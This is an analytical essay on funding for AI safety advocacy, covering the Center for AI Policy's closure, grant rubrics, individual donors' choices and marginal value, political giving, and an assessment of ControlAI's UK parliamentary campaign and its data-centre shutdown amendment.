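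The former research fellow interviewed people who knew the funding world and came away more critical of the Center than before. Several interviewees blamed its own shortcomings more than any general dislike of advocacy. They said it had hired too quickly, which left some people in jobs that didn't suit them and the team short of technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. This fits Open Philanthropy's email. Nobody he spoke to thought the Center had done more harm than good.

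He also believes that funders hold advocacy to too high a standard. Some worry that one group's meetings take up time that legislators would otherwise give to a better group, or that clumsy advocacy could backfire. He replies that an interested legislator is likely to attend more events on the subject. Congressman Bill Foster attended the Center's demonstration day and later went to other groups' events.

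Part of the high bar is unrelated to a group's quality. Many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to a 501(c)(4), and SFF had announced limits on its own grants to such groups in 2025. A government-relations specialist who knew Green-Lowe suggested that funders may also have been wary because hostile press coverage had tied AI safety groups to their wealthy backers, which made federal advocacy riskier for any prominent donor. If institutions rejected a group for reasons like these, an individual who doesn't need a tax deduction or fear the publicity could reasonably fund it.

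Green-Lowe himself suspects a bias towards research, which he also believes has left the field with about three researchers for every advocate. He examined the careers of grantmaking staff at five funders and counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 experts in political advocacy, a ratio of nearly four to one. Only one person clearly qualified as a political expert. He counted five borderline cases as half researcher and half political expert, and gave ten people with minor political experience 15% credit each. Counting all the borderline cases as political experts lowers the ratio to about two to one, while counting them all as researchers raises it to almost nine to one. Political experience was rare on any of these counts, but he offers no direct evidence that this rarity changed the decisions.

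A general bias against advocacy can't easily explain which groups got money. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the year the Center closed, SFF backed Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and it had previously supported the Center itself. Bias doesn't explain the timing either. Funders' staff are very unlikely to have become so much more academic between 2024 and 2025, but by 2025 the Center had more competitors and a record that funders could examine. A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal wondered, without much confidence, whether funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. Tallinn is at least one counterexample, since he invested in Anthropic and still funded the Center.

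The many refusals, however, are weaker evidence against the Center than their number suggests, because the funders did not judge independently. Some told Green-Lowe that they had heard from third parties that the Center wasn't a good use of money. An SFF recommender said, "I'm not a DC insider", and that he had mainly deferred to people who were. If four funders ask the same few people in Washington for advice, their refusals count as little more than one opinion. Weak performance against stronger competitors is probably the best single explanation for the Center's closure. But the high bar meant that a group with a mixed record could lose nearly all its funding at once, and shared advice would have made that more likely.

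In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) argues that the usual grant application requires one person to spot a gap, design a project and run it, although few people are good at all three. She proposes that funders choose promising projects first and then look for someone to lead them. Open Philanthropy liked the Center's policy work but doubted its political skills, so under Kim's system a funder might have paid the Center to write bills for another group to promote.

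### The argument over scoring rubrics

Green-Lowe's broader complaint is that he never learned what the funders wanted. Nobody told him how many meetings, press mentions or changes to bills the Center should have produced for $2 million. He says that if he had known in 2023, he would have either redirected the work or refused the job.

Green-Lowe compares this with his five years helping to run yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Applicants received a written rubric in advance. A programme to rehouse people quickly could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance, and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and the organisers averaged their scores and published the ranking. Federal law required this procedure,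 but he says churches, hospitals and private foundations considered it normal.

He wants AI safety funders to adopt something similar. Each funder would publish its criteria, weight them and score every application. It would use countable measures where possible, such as meetings, papers or laws per dollar. To assess expertise, it would list the kinds of experience it wanted and award points for each kind the team had. Grantmakers could still overrule the total if they explained why in writing. He estimates that designing and explaining such rubrics would cost about half a percent of the money granted, which for Open Philanthropy's AI governance work would be at least $600,000 a year.

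Green-Lowe sent drafts of his criticism to the five funders, and several corrected factual errors. Some grantmakers also defended their methods. One LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal grantmaking criteria, which is wrong, since many foundations publish them. But he added that LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles, and that a single rubric would defeat that purpose. LTFF managers did score each application from −5 to +5, and LTFF made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. Managers did not have to explain what went into their scores, so applicants couldn't learn much from them.

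Another grantmaker feared that groups would chase the targets. If funders reward meetings, an advocate can fill the calendar with junior staffers who have no influence over AI policy. Green-Lowe replies that funders could add points for the quality of meetings. He compares a good rubric to a food-safety checklist, which restaurants can satisfy only by washing the dishes and throwing out old food. *David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests letting applicants see their own scores, and argues that if the criteria track real value, people who work to raise their scores will improve their projects.

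Both replies depend on criteria that measure value. An inspector knows why clean dishes make food safer, and a county can count the people its grants have housed. An advocacy funder knows much less about how meetings lead to laws. Suppose one group has held 400 meetings and made three edits to bills that died, while another has held 60 meetings and made one edit to a bill that passed. A rubric with one point for every ten meetings and ten points for every edit gives the first group 70 points and the second 16. A rubric with one point for every hundred meetings, two for every edit and thirty more for an edit that becomes law gives the first group 10 points and the second about 33.

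The second rubric comes closer to measuring influence, but it also rewards luck, because a group has little control over whether Congress passes anything that year. It would have penalized the Center especially heavily. Scoring the quality of meetings still requires somebody who understands politics to judge which meetings mattered. Edits made in confidence are also hard for an evaluator to verify.

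Even so, writing the weights down would force a funder to state its guess about how much a meeting is worth compared with a law. Colleagues could then challenge that guess, and applicants could point out anything the funder had overlooked. Open Philanthropy's email never explained what political aptitude meant or how the Center had fallen short, so Green-Lowe had little to answer or correct. A page of reasons would have fixed most of that, even without a points system.

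Green-Lowe would also like funders to estimate how much risk each grant removes. An LTFF manager once suggested a unit to him, the "micro-doom", which is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points prevents 100 micro-dooms. If the Center did that with its yearly budget of $1.6 million, each micro-doom prevented would cost $16,000. The manager later gave up on the idea and came to think that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe answers that people who can't estimate a grant's value even to the nearest factor of ten shouldn't be choosing between grants.

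That goes too far. A funder comparing two groups that lobby for the same bill doesn't need to know how much the bill would reduce risk, because the answer affects both groups equally. It needs to know only which group is more likely to get the bill passed, and someone with experience of Congress may have a good idea. Comparing a lobbying group with a research institute is different, because the unknown values don't cancel out. Green-Lowe's demand for explicit estimates is therefore much more reasonable when funders divide money between research and advocacy than when they choose among advocacy groups.

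### What funders have published since

No major AI safety funder appears to have adopted a points-based rubric for advocacy grants since Green-Lowe's complaint. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller funder that grew out of LTFF, lists a clear theory of change and a track record among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*, but adds that it will sometimes fund a project whose case is vaguer. It doesn't specify how much each criterion counts.

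In 2026, SFF introduced a different kind of rubric. An AI tool checks recommenders' notes against seven features that made past notes useful, and suggests improvements. It grades how well recommenders have explained their judgements, and they can ignore it. SFF also publishes the amounts that each panel recommended. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that recommenders supported beyond what Tallinn paid for. Other donors can see from these records how strongly the recommenders favoured a group, but not their reasons.

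The newest large funding platform relies even less on fixed criteria. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a version of the S-process open to many funders, with a first round of roughly $15 million to $25 million. Evaluators rank projects by whatever method they like and need not look at every application. They can explain their rankings in writing or in recorded debates, and funders use these explanations to decide which evaluators to trust. When two funders want to support the same group, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If their budgets are equal and their limits are $100,000 and $150,000, each pays half of the first $100,000 and the funder with the higher limit pays the last $50,000.

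Evaluators on the platform receive 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $1 million earns $20,000. They earn more by winning funders' trust, through either good judgement or persuasive writing. Funders can read the evaluators' arguments before committing any money, whereas most applicants to Open Philanthropy or LTFF could not read the arguments behind those organisations' decisions. But Habryka advises funders who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours reading and watching, or about 50 hours if they want to choose the groups themselves. Few people giving away $5,000 would do that, and the platform is meant for donors likely to give at least $50,000 in a round.

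LTFF closed in August 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), its managers decided against handing the name to a new team because they thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Legal trouble had also influenced what they funded. Grants close to policy and advocacy were among those that created disproportionate work and risk for the charity that housed the fund, and the lead manager had begun to avoid proposals that didn't fit its procedures. An advocacy group could therefore lose a grant for reasons other than quality.

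The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, addresses one part of Green-Lowe's criticism, his finding that almost nobody in AI safety grantmaking had experience of mainstream philanthropy. Its full-time team includes a director with 16 years in the non-profit sector, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Coefficient Giving had paused its open call for AI governance proposals by March 2026, partly to give its staff more time for active grantmaking. Published criteria are less useful to an advocacy group when the funder decides whom to approach.

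## How individual donors choose, and what their extra dollars change

Some individual donors would rather judge advocacy groups themselves than rely on these funders. One of them, Michael Dickens, writes in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that he isn't qualified to evaluate AI policy organisations but doesn't trust anyone else enough to do it for him. He planned to donate $40,000 in both 2024 and 2025, and published his reasons each year.

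Dickens would have preferred to follow an expert and looked for one. But polls suggested that people with better social skills than his had greatly underestimated how palatable the public would find talk of extinction. He concluded that he had been overrating other people's judgement and underrating his own. He now also thinks that a large minority of people in AI safety predictably make things worse.

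### How two donors judged the groups

For *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens listed every AI policy organisation he could find and spent an hour or two on each of 28. He mainly wanted groups that try to persuade policymakers, focus on extinction risk, work on US policy and are short of money. Only three met all four criteria: the Center for AI Policy, PauseAI US, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers.

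His first choice, the AI Safety and Governance Fund, met fewer of the criteria. It was essentially a one-man project to test which messages about AI risk persuade people. He liked that it was cheap, but because its budget was so small, he didn't want to supply too much of it. He planned to give it $5,000, gave another $5,000 to PauseAI Global, and set aside $30,000 for PauseAI US. He ranked third the Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money the following year, partly because he expected institutional funders to dislike its message.

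By 2025 Dickens was more confident that peaceful protests work, though the good evidence covers only nationwide protests. He had also come to value PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns, such as one in May 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. He knew of no other group running such campaigns, and no grantmaker supported PauseAI US. He therefore planned to give it the whole $40,000, about 16% of what it had spent in 2024.

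In 2024 Dickens built a rough model in which policy work was about three times as cost-effective as technical research. The ratio rose above 1,000 under more pessimistic assumptions about research, and fell below one if he assumed a roughly even chance of solving the technical problem without government help. But he had already chosen policy. He says that if the model had favored research, he would have changed the model, and that he would have changed his mind only if no reasonable inputs favored policy. The model shows which assumptions his choice depends on, but it isn't independent evidence for that choice.

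Readers disputed both the group and the strategy. One commenter on the 2024 post said PauseAI had made overconfident claims that would lead people who know about cybersecurity to dismiss everything else it said. They considered donations to PauseAI US "net-negative" and thought Dickens should at least switch to PauseAI Global, whose leaders had edited the claims after a conversation.

Another commenter thought Dickens had considered only cases in which working inside an institution went badly, and offered Abraham Lincoln as a counterexample, since he could help end slavery because he had gained power in a government that enforced it. The commenter also suggested that survival may depend on how much AI companies spend on safety at a critical moment, so donors should ask how much a campaign reduces the companies' goodwill. Dickens replied that the comment had made him less certain, but that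 the argument about goodwill relied on several strong assumptions, including that making AI safe is basically easy.

Zvi Mowshowitz also urges donors to trust their own judgement, especially about policy. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he gives his confidence in each group and estimates how much more money it could use, drawing mainly on two of his rounds as an SFF recommender. He relies heavily on track records and on what well-placed people tell him, because it is so hard to know which policy work is effective.

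The two donors disagree sharply about some groups but agree about others, including Palisade and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to frontier AI development.

| Group | Dickens | Mowshowitz, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | A top candidate in 2024 and 2025 | High confidence; could use over $2 million |
| MIRI | Fifth choice in 2024; liked it better in 2025 | High confidence, for donors who share its views; could use over $2 million |
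| Center for AI Safety | Good, but already well funded (2024) | High confidence; could use over $2 million |
| The Future Society | Would not fund (2024) | High confidence; could use over $2 million |
| Center for Long-Term Resilience | Would not fund (2024) | Low confidence, which he still considers praise; could use over $2 million |

Dickens read some of The Future Society's publications and found almost nothing in them about extinction. Mowshowitz had heard from sources he considers credible that the group helped get frontier AI into the EU's AI Act and substantially improved the code of practice that followed. Both could be right, since a group can publish dull reports and still negotiate well. Dickens doubts that this happens often, because he sees no reason to expect a group whose public work is poor to do better work in private. A donor without contacts can only judge by publications,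 as Dickens did, and will miss any group whose best work is confidential.

Research also takes time. Dickens's 2024 review would have taken 28 to 56 hours at an hour or two per organisation, which is reasonable for a $40,000 donation but not for a $500 one. Mowshowitz advises small donors to check only as much as the gift justifies. Many will rely on someone else's conclusions. One reader told Dickens that his posts had inspired much of their giving, which came to almost $30,000 in a year, 70% of it to AI policy groups. If many readers do this, their donations no longer reflect independent judgements.

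Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Giving Tuesday* that he had no time to update his guide for the 2026 giving season. In a newer overview, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) argues that grassroots groups are badly underfunded and need money within weeks. Gates founded one such group, and most of the summaries come from the groups themselves, without independent checks, so the overview is more useful for finding groups than for choosing between them.

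### What the next dollar buys

After choosing a group, a donor still has to work out what an extra gift would change. ControlAI estimates that raising the chance of a ban by one percentage point costs $5 million at annual budgets up to $50 million, and $22.5 million between $50 million and $500 million. The average over the whole $500 million is $16.7 million per point, which understates the cost of each point beyond the first $50 million.

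Even these numbers are averages over wide budget ranges, so to value a single gift, a donor has to guess how the chance of a ban changes within those ranges. On one simple curve that fits both of ControlAI's estimates, the chance triples each time the budget grows tenfold.

| Yearly budget | Chance of a ban | Average cost per point so far | Cost per point for the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.3% | $1.5 million | $3.1 million |
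| $50 million | 10% | $5 million | $10.5 million |
| $500 million | 30% | $16.7 million | $35 million |

On this curve, the next dollar always adds a little less than half as much to the chance of a ban as the average dollar before it. A $10,000 gift to a campaign that already has $50 million would raise that chance by about 1 in 100,000.

The real curve may look different. Suppose a campaign achieves nothing until it has $30 million a year, and the next $20 million buys all ten points. A gift is wasted if the total stays below $30 million, but above that level it buys a point for every $2 million. A donor who considers every total from zero to $50 million equally likely can ignore the shape of the curve, because either way their gift buys, on average, one point per $5 million.

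For comparison, Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* post reproduces a recent calculation by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, which found that the organisation would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act ten years early. The Act restricts shipping between US ports. A donor who thinks a ban on superintelligence would prevent extinction should be willing to pay far more for each percentage point. The prices in the table are therefore unlikely to deter such a donor, unless they doubt that the money would raise the chance of a ban at all.

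### What other funders would have done

A gift can also change how much other donors give. Suppose a large funder intends to cover 60% of whatever a group still needs. A $1,000 donation from someone else reduces that need by $1,000, so the funder gives $600 less. The group ends up with an extra $400, and the funder has $600 to give elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on what the donor thinks of the funder. Nothing is lost if the funder's next choice is just as good, but if it is half as good, the $1,000 does as much as $700 would have done with no funder involved. In 2024 Dickens didn't mind freeing up SFF's money, because he generally liked its grants. He distrusted Open Philanthropy's judgement on AI policy, so he would presumably have been much less willing to free up its money.

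Dickens chose PauseAI US partly because it had no institutional money to displace. But professional funders may have had good reasons to turn a group down. Mowshowitz calls this adverse selection: the obvious good opportunities have probably been funded already, so the obvious ones that remain are those other people passed over. He advises donors to look for cases where they know why others haven't given, ideally because they know the people involved and large funders don't. Dickens's explanation for PauseAI US is that institutions dislike protests. If he is right, the lack of institutional funding is weak evidence of how well or badly the group is run.

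Donors who worry too much about displacement may all wait for someone else to pay. Lightcone Commons writes that in non-profit funding "everyone wants to be last". Its cost-splitting system is meant to prevent this and charges a total fee of 5% of the grants.

Mowshowitz objects to the waiting because it rewards bad planning. Suppose a group can afford either its lobbyist or its newsletter, and needs donations for the other. If it sensibly pays the lobbyist first, a donor who looks only at the next dollar sees a request for a newsletter. If it pays for the newsletter first, the same donor sees a valuable lobbyist about to lose their job, so the group raises more money by planning badly. He therefore wants donors to give some weight to good past work and not to insist on being the funder of last resort.

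Matching offers can increase how much a group gains from a donation. Dickens reported that SFF agreed to match 2025 donations to MIRI up to $1.3 million and to Palisade up to $900,000. If SFF would otherwise have spent the money elsewhere, a $1,000 gift to Palisade brings it $2,000 but leaves $1,000 less for SFF's other choices. If SFF would have given Palisade the money anyway, the match adds nothing.

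### How the tax deduction changes the comparison

For a donor who deducts at a 35% rate, giving $1,000 to a 501(c)(3) costs the same as giving $650 to a 501(c)(4), so the 501(c)(4) would have to do about 54% more with each dollar to achieve as much.

Displacement may make up some of the difference. In the online discussion *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Eevee (2025) points out that large foundations can easily fill a 501(c)(3)'s funding gap but face restrictions on giving to a 501(c)(4). Suppose the two groups are equally effective, and a foundation would have filled 60% of the 501(c)(3)'s gap and none of the 501(c)(4)'s. The table shows what each gift is worth in dollars spent by a group of that quality.

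| The foundation's next choice | $1,000 to the 501(c)(3) | $650 to the 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | $400 | $650 |
| Half as good as these groups | $700 | $650 |
| Equally good | $1,000 | $650 |

The 501(c)(4) is the better choice only if the donor thinks the foundation's next grant is less than about 42% as good. So a donor who expects foundations to spend sensibly should usually take the deduction, unless the 501(c)(4) is clearly more effective.

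The answer changes for donors who get little or no tax deduction. Eevee notes that many Americans, including some with six-figure incomes, take the standard deduction instead of itemizing their gifts. For them, giving to a 501(c)(3) has little tax advantage. Mowshowitz would give first to the Center for AI Safety's 501(c)(4) if taxes made no difference.

Most of Dickens's charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives donors a tax deduction when they contribute and lets them choose charities later. He can't use it for a 501(c)(4), so he ranks those groups separately. PauseAI US came first on his list of tax-deductible options. ControlAI was his tentative favourite among the 501(c)(4)s because he found it the most transparent and the most focused on extinction. In 2024 he passed over ControlAI, which then worked only in the UK. He had several unanswered questions about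 the 501(c)(4)s, including how far to trust ARI, which he found opaque.

### How much a group can absorb

A group's room for more funding is the amount it could use before the value of each extra dollar falls sharply. Balsa Research, the small group behind Mowshowitz's Jones Act campaign, describes its own unusually clearly in a letter he reprinted. It could carry on much as it is and hire a part-time editor with $250,000, or grow as fast as it thinks realistic in a year with $650,000. Most of the difference would pay for two analysts at about $150,000 each and a part-time legislative drafter at about $80,000. A donor can see what a gift within that range would buy, and that money above $650,000 might sit unused until the following year.

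A large request doesn't prove that a group has room to grow. Mowshowitz observed in 2025 that everyone seemed eager to double their staff. He was confident that the Institute for Law and AI, which does legal research, deserved funding, but much less sure that it should grow a lot. Dickens had liked the AI Safety and Governance Fund's work but gave it nothing more in 2025 because he wasn't sure how well message testing would scale.

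For an advocacy group, the main uncertainty is whether the tenth hire will do as well as the first. The first advocate can start with the most receptive legislators. Suppose each new advocate wins over a tenth of the persuadable legislators who are left. The tenth advocate then achieves only 39% as much as the first, and an eleventh would achieve 35%. The average for the first ten is 65%. A donor who expected the eleventh to match that average would overestimate the effect of their money by almost a factor of two.

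Later hires may also have advantages. They can use existing briefing material and mention legislators who have already signed. They may free the founder from jobs that someone else could do better. Balsa says its output rose significantly after it hired a full-time analyst in Washington in May 2026. But the analyst was its second employee, and a tenth may not add as much. The Center for AI Policy's experience also suggests that fast hiring can put people in jobs that don't suit them. A donor considering funding a large expansion should ask how the group's three or four most recent hires have performed, because the average over its whole history will probably overstate what new hires would add.

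### Giving to candidates instead

Some donors think the best opportunities are in elections. In the discussion that Eevee started in October 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors the safety plans of AI companies, wrote that some gifts to politicians and political action committees (PACs) seemed "5x as impactful as the best c4s". He gave no calculation and invited US residents who might give at least $20,000 to contact him privately.

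He could be right. The law caps many of these gifts, so one rich donor can't meet the whole need. A contact at ARI told Dickens that some of the best opportunities therefore depend on small donors. Legislators can also do things that outside groups can't, such as sponsoring bills. Dickens was considering two candidates for Congress who had sponsored AI safety laws in their states, Scott Wiener (California's SB 53) and Alex Bores (New York's RAISE Act). He wondered whether they would propose anything strong enough to prevent extinction.

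Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, spent $8.2 million against Bores, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Lasher's position makes the loss less bad for Bores's donors, but it also means that a victory would have achieved less than they hoped. The value of a gift depends on the difference between the candidate and the likely alternative. If the alternative would do 80% as much for AI safety, the gift loses four-fifths of its apparent value, enough to cancel a fivefold advantage in cost-effectiveness.

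Safety-minded PACs also had much more money by October 2026 than when Stein-Perlman wrote. Public First, which Anthropic backs, had just given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, and a newer PAC, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Super PACs can accept unlimited sums, so a large donor can easily replace a small gift to one. Gifts to a candidate's own campaign are capped, which makes them harder to replace. Stein-Perlman's multiplier was one well-informed person's impression at a particular time. It may still hold for some close races, but other donors can't tell which ones without his reasoning.

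### Giving now or waiting for AI-company money

Donors also have to decide when to give, because much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff roughly estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give away about $37 billion more each year (quoted in Kling, 2026, *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*). Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that about $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic's listing took place on November 19, 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). The company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

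These sums go to every kind of cause, but 1% of $37 billion would give AI advocacy $370 million a year, about eighteen times the rough 2025 estimate of what direct advocacy received.

A donor who expects this has a good reason to give early. On the curve through ControlAI's estimates, a dollar achieves about 30% as much once the budget has grown tenfold, so a donor who waited would have to more than triple their money to have the same effect. If the chance of such growth were one in two, they would still need a return of more than 50%. Gates adds that it takes time to move money and more time to turn it into results, so groups that hire now will be readier to use larger sums later. But if new donors would have paid for the same hire next year, an early gift buys only one extra year of that person's work.

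The new money may not reach all groups equally. Mowshowitz expected some AI-company employees to put their money in donor-advised funds, which can't support 501(c)(4)s. Those groups could stay short of money while 501(c)(3)s have plenty, so an individual's gift to a 501(c)(4) would remain valuable for longer. Employees of AI companies may also hesitate to fund a group that wants to ban what their employer is trying to build.

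The money may not come at all if AI companies' share prices collapse. In October 2026, Austin Chen asked a few informed people how likely a drastic fall, such as 80%, was within two years (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). One said that Claude estimated 10% and that their own guess would be higher, if anything. Chen suspects that existing funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so their funding could shrink at the same time as the new money. Another respondent thought this might not matter much because money would be worth much less in that world, presumably because dangerous AI would be further away. The loss would still matter to a group that had doubled its staff in expectation of the windfall. A donor who pays for a new hire could reduce that risk by also promising the second year's salary.

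## What meetings, signatures and views can show

Donors mostly learn about advocacy groups' work from the groups' own counts of meetings, signatures and views, and people draw very different conclusions from these counts. The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional offices, but this didn't persuade its funders to keep it open. ControlAI, however, treats its own numbers as proof. After little more than a year of briefing lawmakers, Miotti wrote that "we have proven" that taking extinction risk directly to democratic institutions works.

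A count of meetings, signatures or views is evidence of influence only if influential groups are more likely to reach it than groups that change nothing. In an invented example, one campaign in ten eventually changes a law. A hundred lawmakers sign on within the first two years in 80% of the campaigns that succeed, but also in 60% of those that fail. A campaign with a hundred signatures then has a 13% chance of success, and a campaign without them has a 5% chance. The signatures help a donor rule out weak groups but barely help identify those that will succeed. If ministers adopt part of the proposal early on in 30% of the successful campaigns and only 3% of the failures, early adoption raises a campaign's estimated chance of success from 10% to 53%.

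### ControlAI's funnel

ControlAI's method works like a sales funnel. Staff write to lawmakers who have never heard of the group, brief those who agree to meet, and ask each one to sign a statement. They then ask signatories to speak publicly and to act in parliament, for example by securing a debate or tabling an amendment. Fewer lawmakers remain at each step, so the group can see where it is losing them.

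The fullest UK figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by the pseudonymous lgonza and a colleague. ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards.

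That rate can't account for all the signatures. Even if each of 160 meetings had been with a different uncommitted politician, they would have produced only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so signatories must have agreed by email or before their meeting began. The study leaves such people out of the rate, and their signatures are weak evidence about whether briefings change minds. The rate probably also overstates how persuadable the average lawmaker is, because a lawmaker who agrees to meet a stranger about extinction risk is likely to be more curious than one who ignored the email.

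Emails from the public produced few signatures. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which according to the study led to five to ten signatures, or at least a thousand emails per signatory.

The pace may also have slowed. Miotti counted more than 110 UK supporters up to January 2026, or about eight a month. By early May the total had risen by at most 15, or about five a month. ControlAI may have signed up the most willing lawmakers first, or its advisers may have spent the spring on other work.

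What a count includes also matters. ControlAI advertises more than 100 briefings for "members of Congress and staff". lgonza's breakdown for roughly the first nine months is 18 members of Congress, plus staff at more than 90 offices. Similarly, ControlAI's supporters had sent 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers by January, but the messages came from about 30,000 people, which is the number a politician thinking about votes will care about.

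### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza's study set out to test whether 125 signatures in sixteen months is a lot. It compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that ControlAI's is "among the fastest and most resource-efficient advocacy campaigns" in recent British politics.

The study's writers disclose close ties to ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that collaborates with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded the network and belong to it. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. Because of this conflict of interest, the writers published their calculations and invited criticism.

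A natural measure of efficiency is signatures per staff-year, where a staff-year is one person working on parliament for one year. ControlAI had about three UK advisers working for sixteen months, or about four staff-years. The table applies the same calculation to three other campaigns that collected lawmakers' names for a specific demand. Zero Hour campaigns for a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a climate law.

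| Campaign | Lawmakers signed | Time | Parliamentary staff | Signatures per staff-year | Counting MPs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | About 31 | About 12 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 | 17 to 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | About 12 months | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 | 17 to 29 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 |

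ControlAI's 31 is in the middle of Zero Hour's range and only slightly above the top of the People's Pledge's. The study doesn't establish whether Zero Hour had one or two people working on parliament, so it's unclear whether ControlAI did better than Zero Hour. On MPs alone, ControlAI ranks below both Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. MPs deserve extra weight because a government depends on its majority in the Commons, while members of devolved legislatures can't vote on UK laws.

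Some differences between the campaigns make ControlAI's results more impressive. Few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started, and it had no help comparable to what Zero Hour and the People's Pledge had. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and has about 75,000 registered supporters. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, when polls already showed 61% of the public in favour of a referendum. However, Zero Hour's rate is an average over more than five years, including years after its most willing supporters had signed, while ControlAI's covers only its start.

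The figures support the more modest claim that ControlAI recruits about as efficiently as good campaigns on much more familiar subjects. That is a real achievement for a new group, but it doesn't support the study's conclusion about cost-effectiveness, not least because the comparison counts staff rather than money.

The study's eight comparators are all well known and fairly successful, which makes matching them more impressive but limits what the study could find. A donor who wants to know what a hundred signatures are worth also needs to see campaigns that collected a hundred and then achieved nothing, and the study didn't look for those. Several of the eight are also hard to compare with ControlAI. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months during the war in Gaza. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts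 the members of parliamentary groups it has supported over 40 years.

### What the lawmakers signed

The study rates ControlAI's request to lawmakers as a "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour's request to back a particular bill. That seems generous. Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's statement call on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had already made that promise, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. Signatories also endorse the bolder claim that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but the statement doesn't include a call for the ban that ControlAI wants.

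Support for a more demanding request doesn't reliably lead to more policy change. The 412 MPs who supported the Big Ask signed an early day motion, a formal statement that requires almost nothing of an MP, and the Climate Change Act followed. lgonza credits Zero Hour with winning 246 supporters for a much more demanding request, but doesn't credit it with a law. A donor therefore has to look at what signatories did after signing.

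Some peers have clearly thought about the subject. Lord Fairfax secured a debate on AI risks in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 and warned that there might be only about five years to act, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The Lords debated superintelligence again on 29 January. These are probably the two debates that ControlAI counts among its results. In the second, a speaker recalled Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee, which proposed a limit on experiments with human embryos before scientists could reach it (Parallel Parliament transcript). Baroness Harding probably understands the problem, since she found her own analogy for it, but ControlAI may never have briefed her.

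The debates had little visible effect on ministers at first. Between the two debates, the government told the Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

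### What became of the kill-switch amendment

ControlAI's most concrete result at the time of the study was an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The group helped to draft the amendment, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled it on 18 March 2026. NC12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency in which an AI system was compromising important computer networks and creating a risk of catastrophe. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could have appealed to the High Court. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

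ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. With Sobel, that makes 12 MPs, about a quarter of the number who had signed ControlAI's statement by May (roughly 46).

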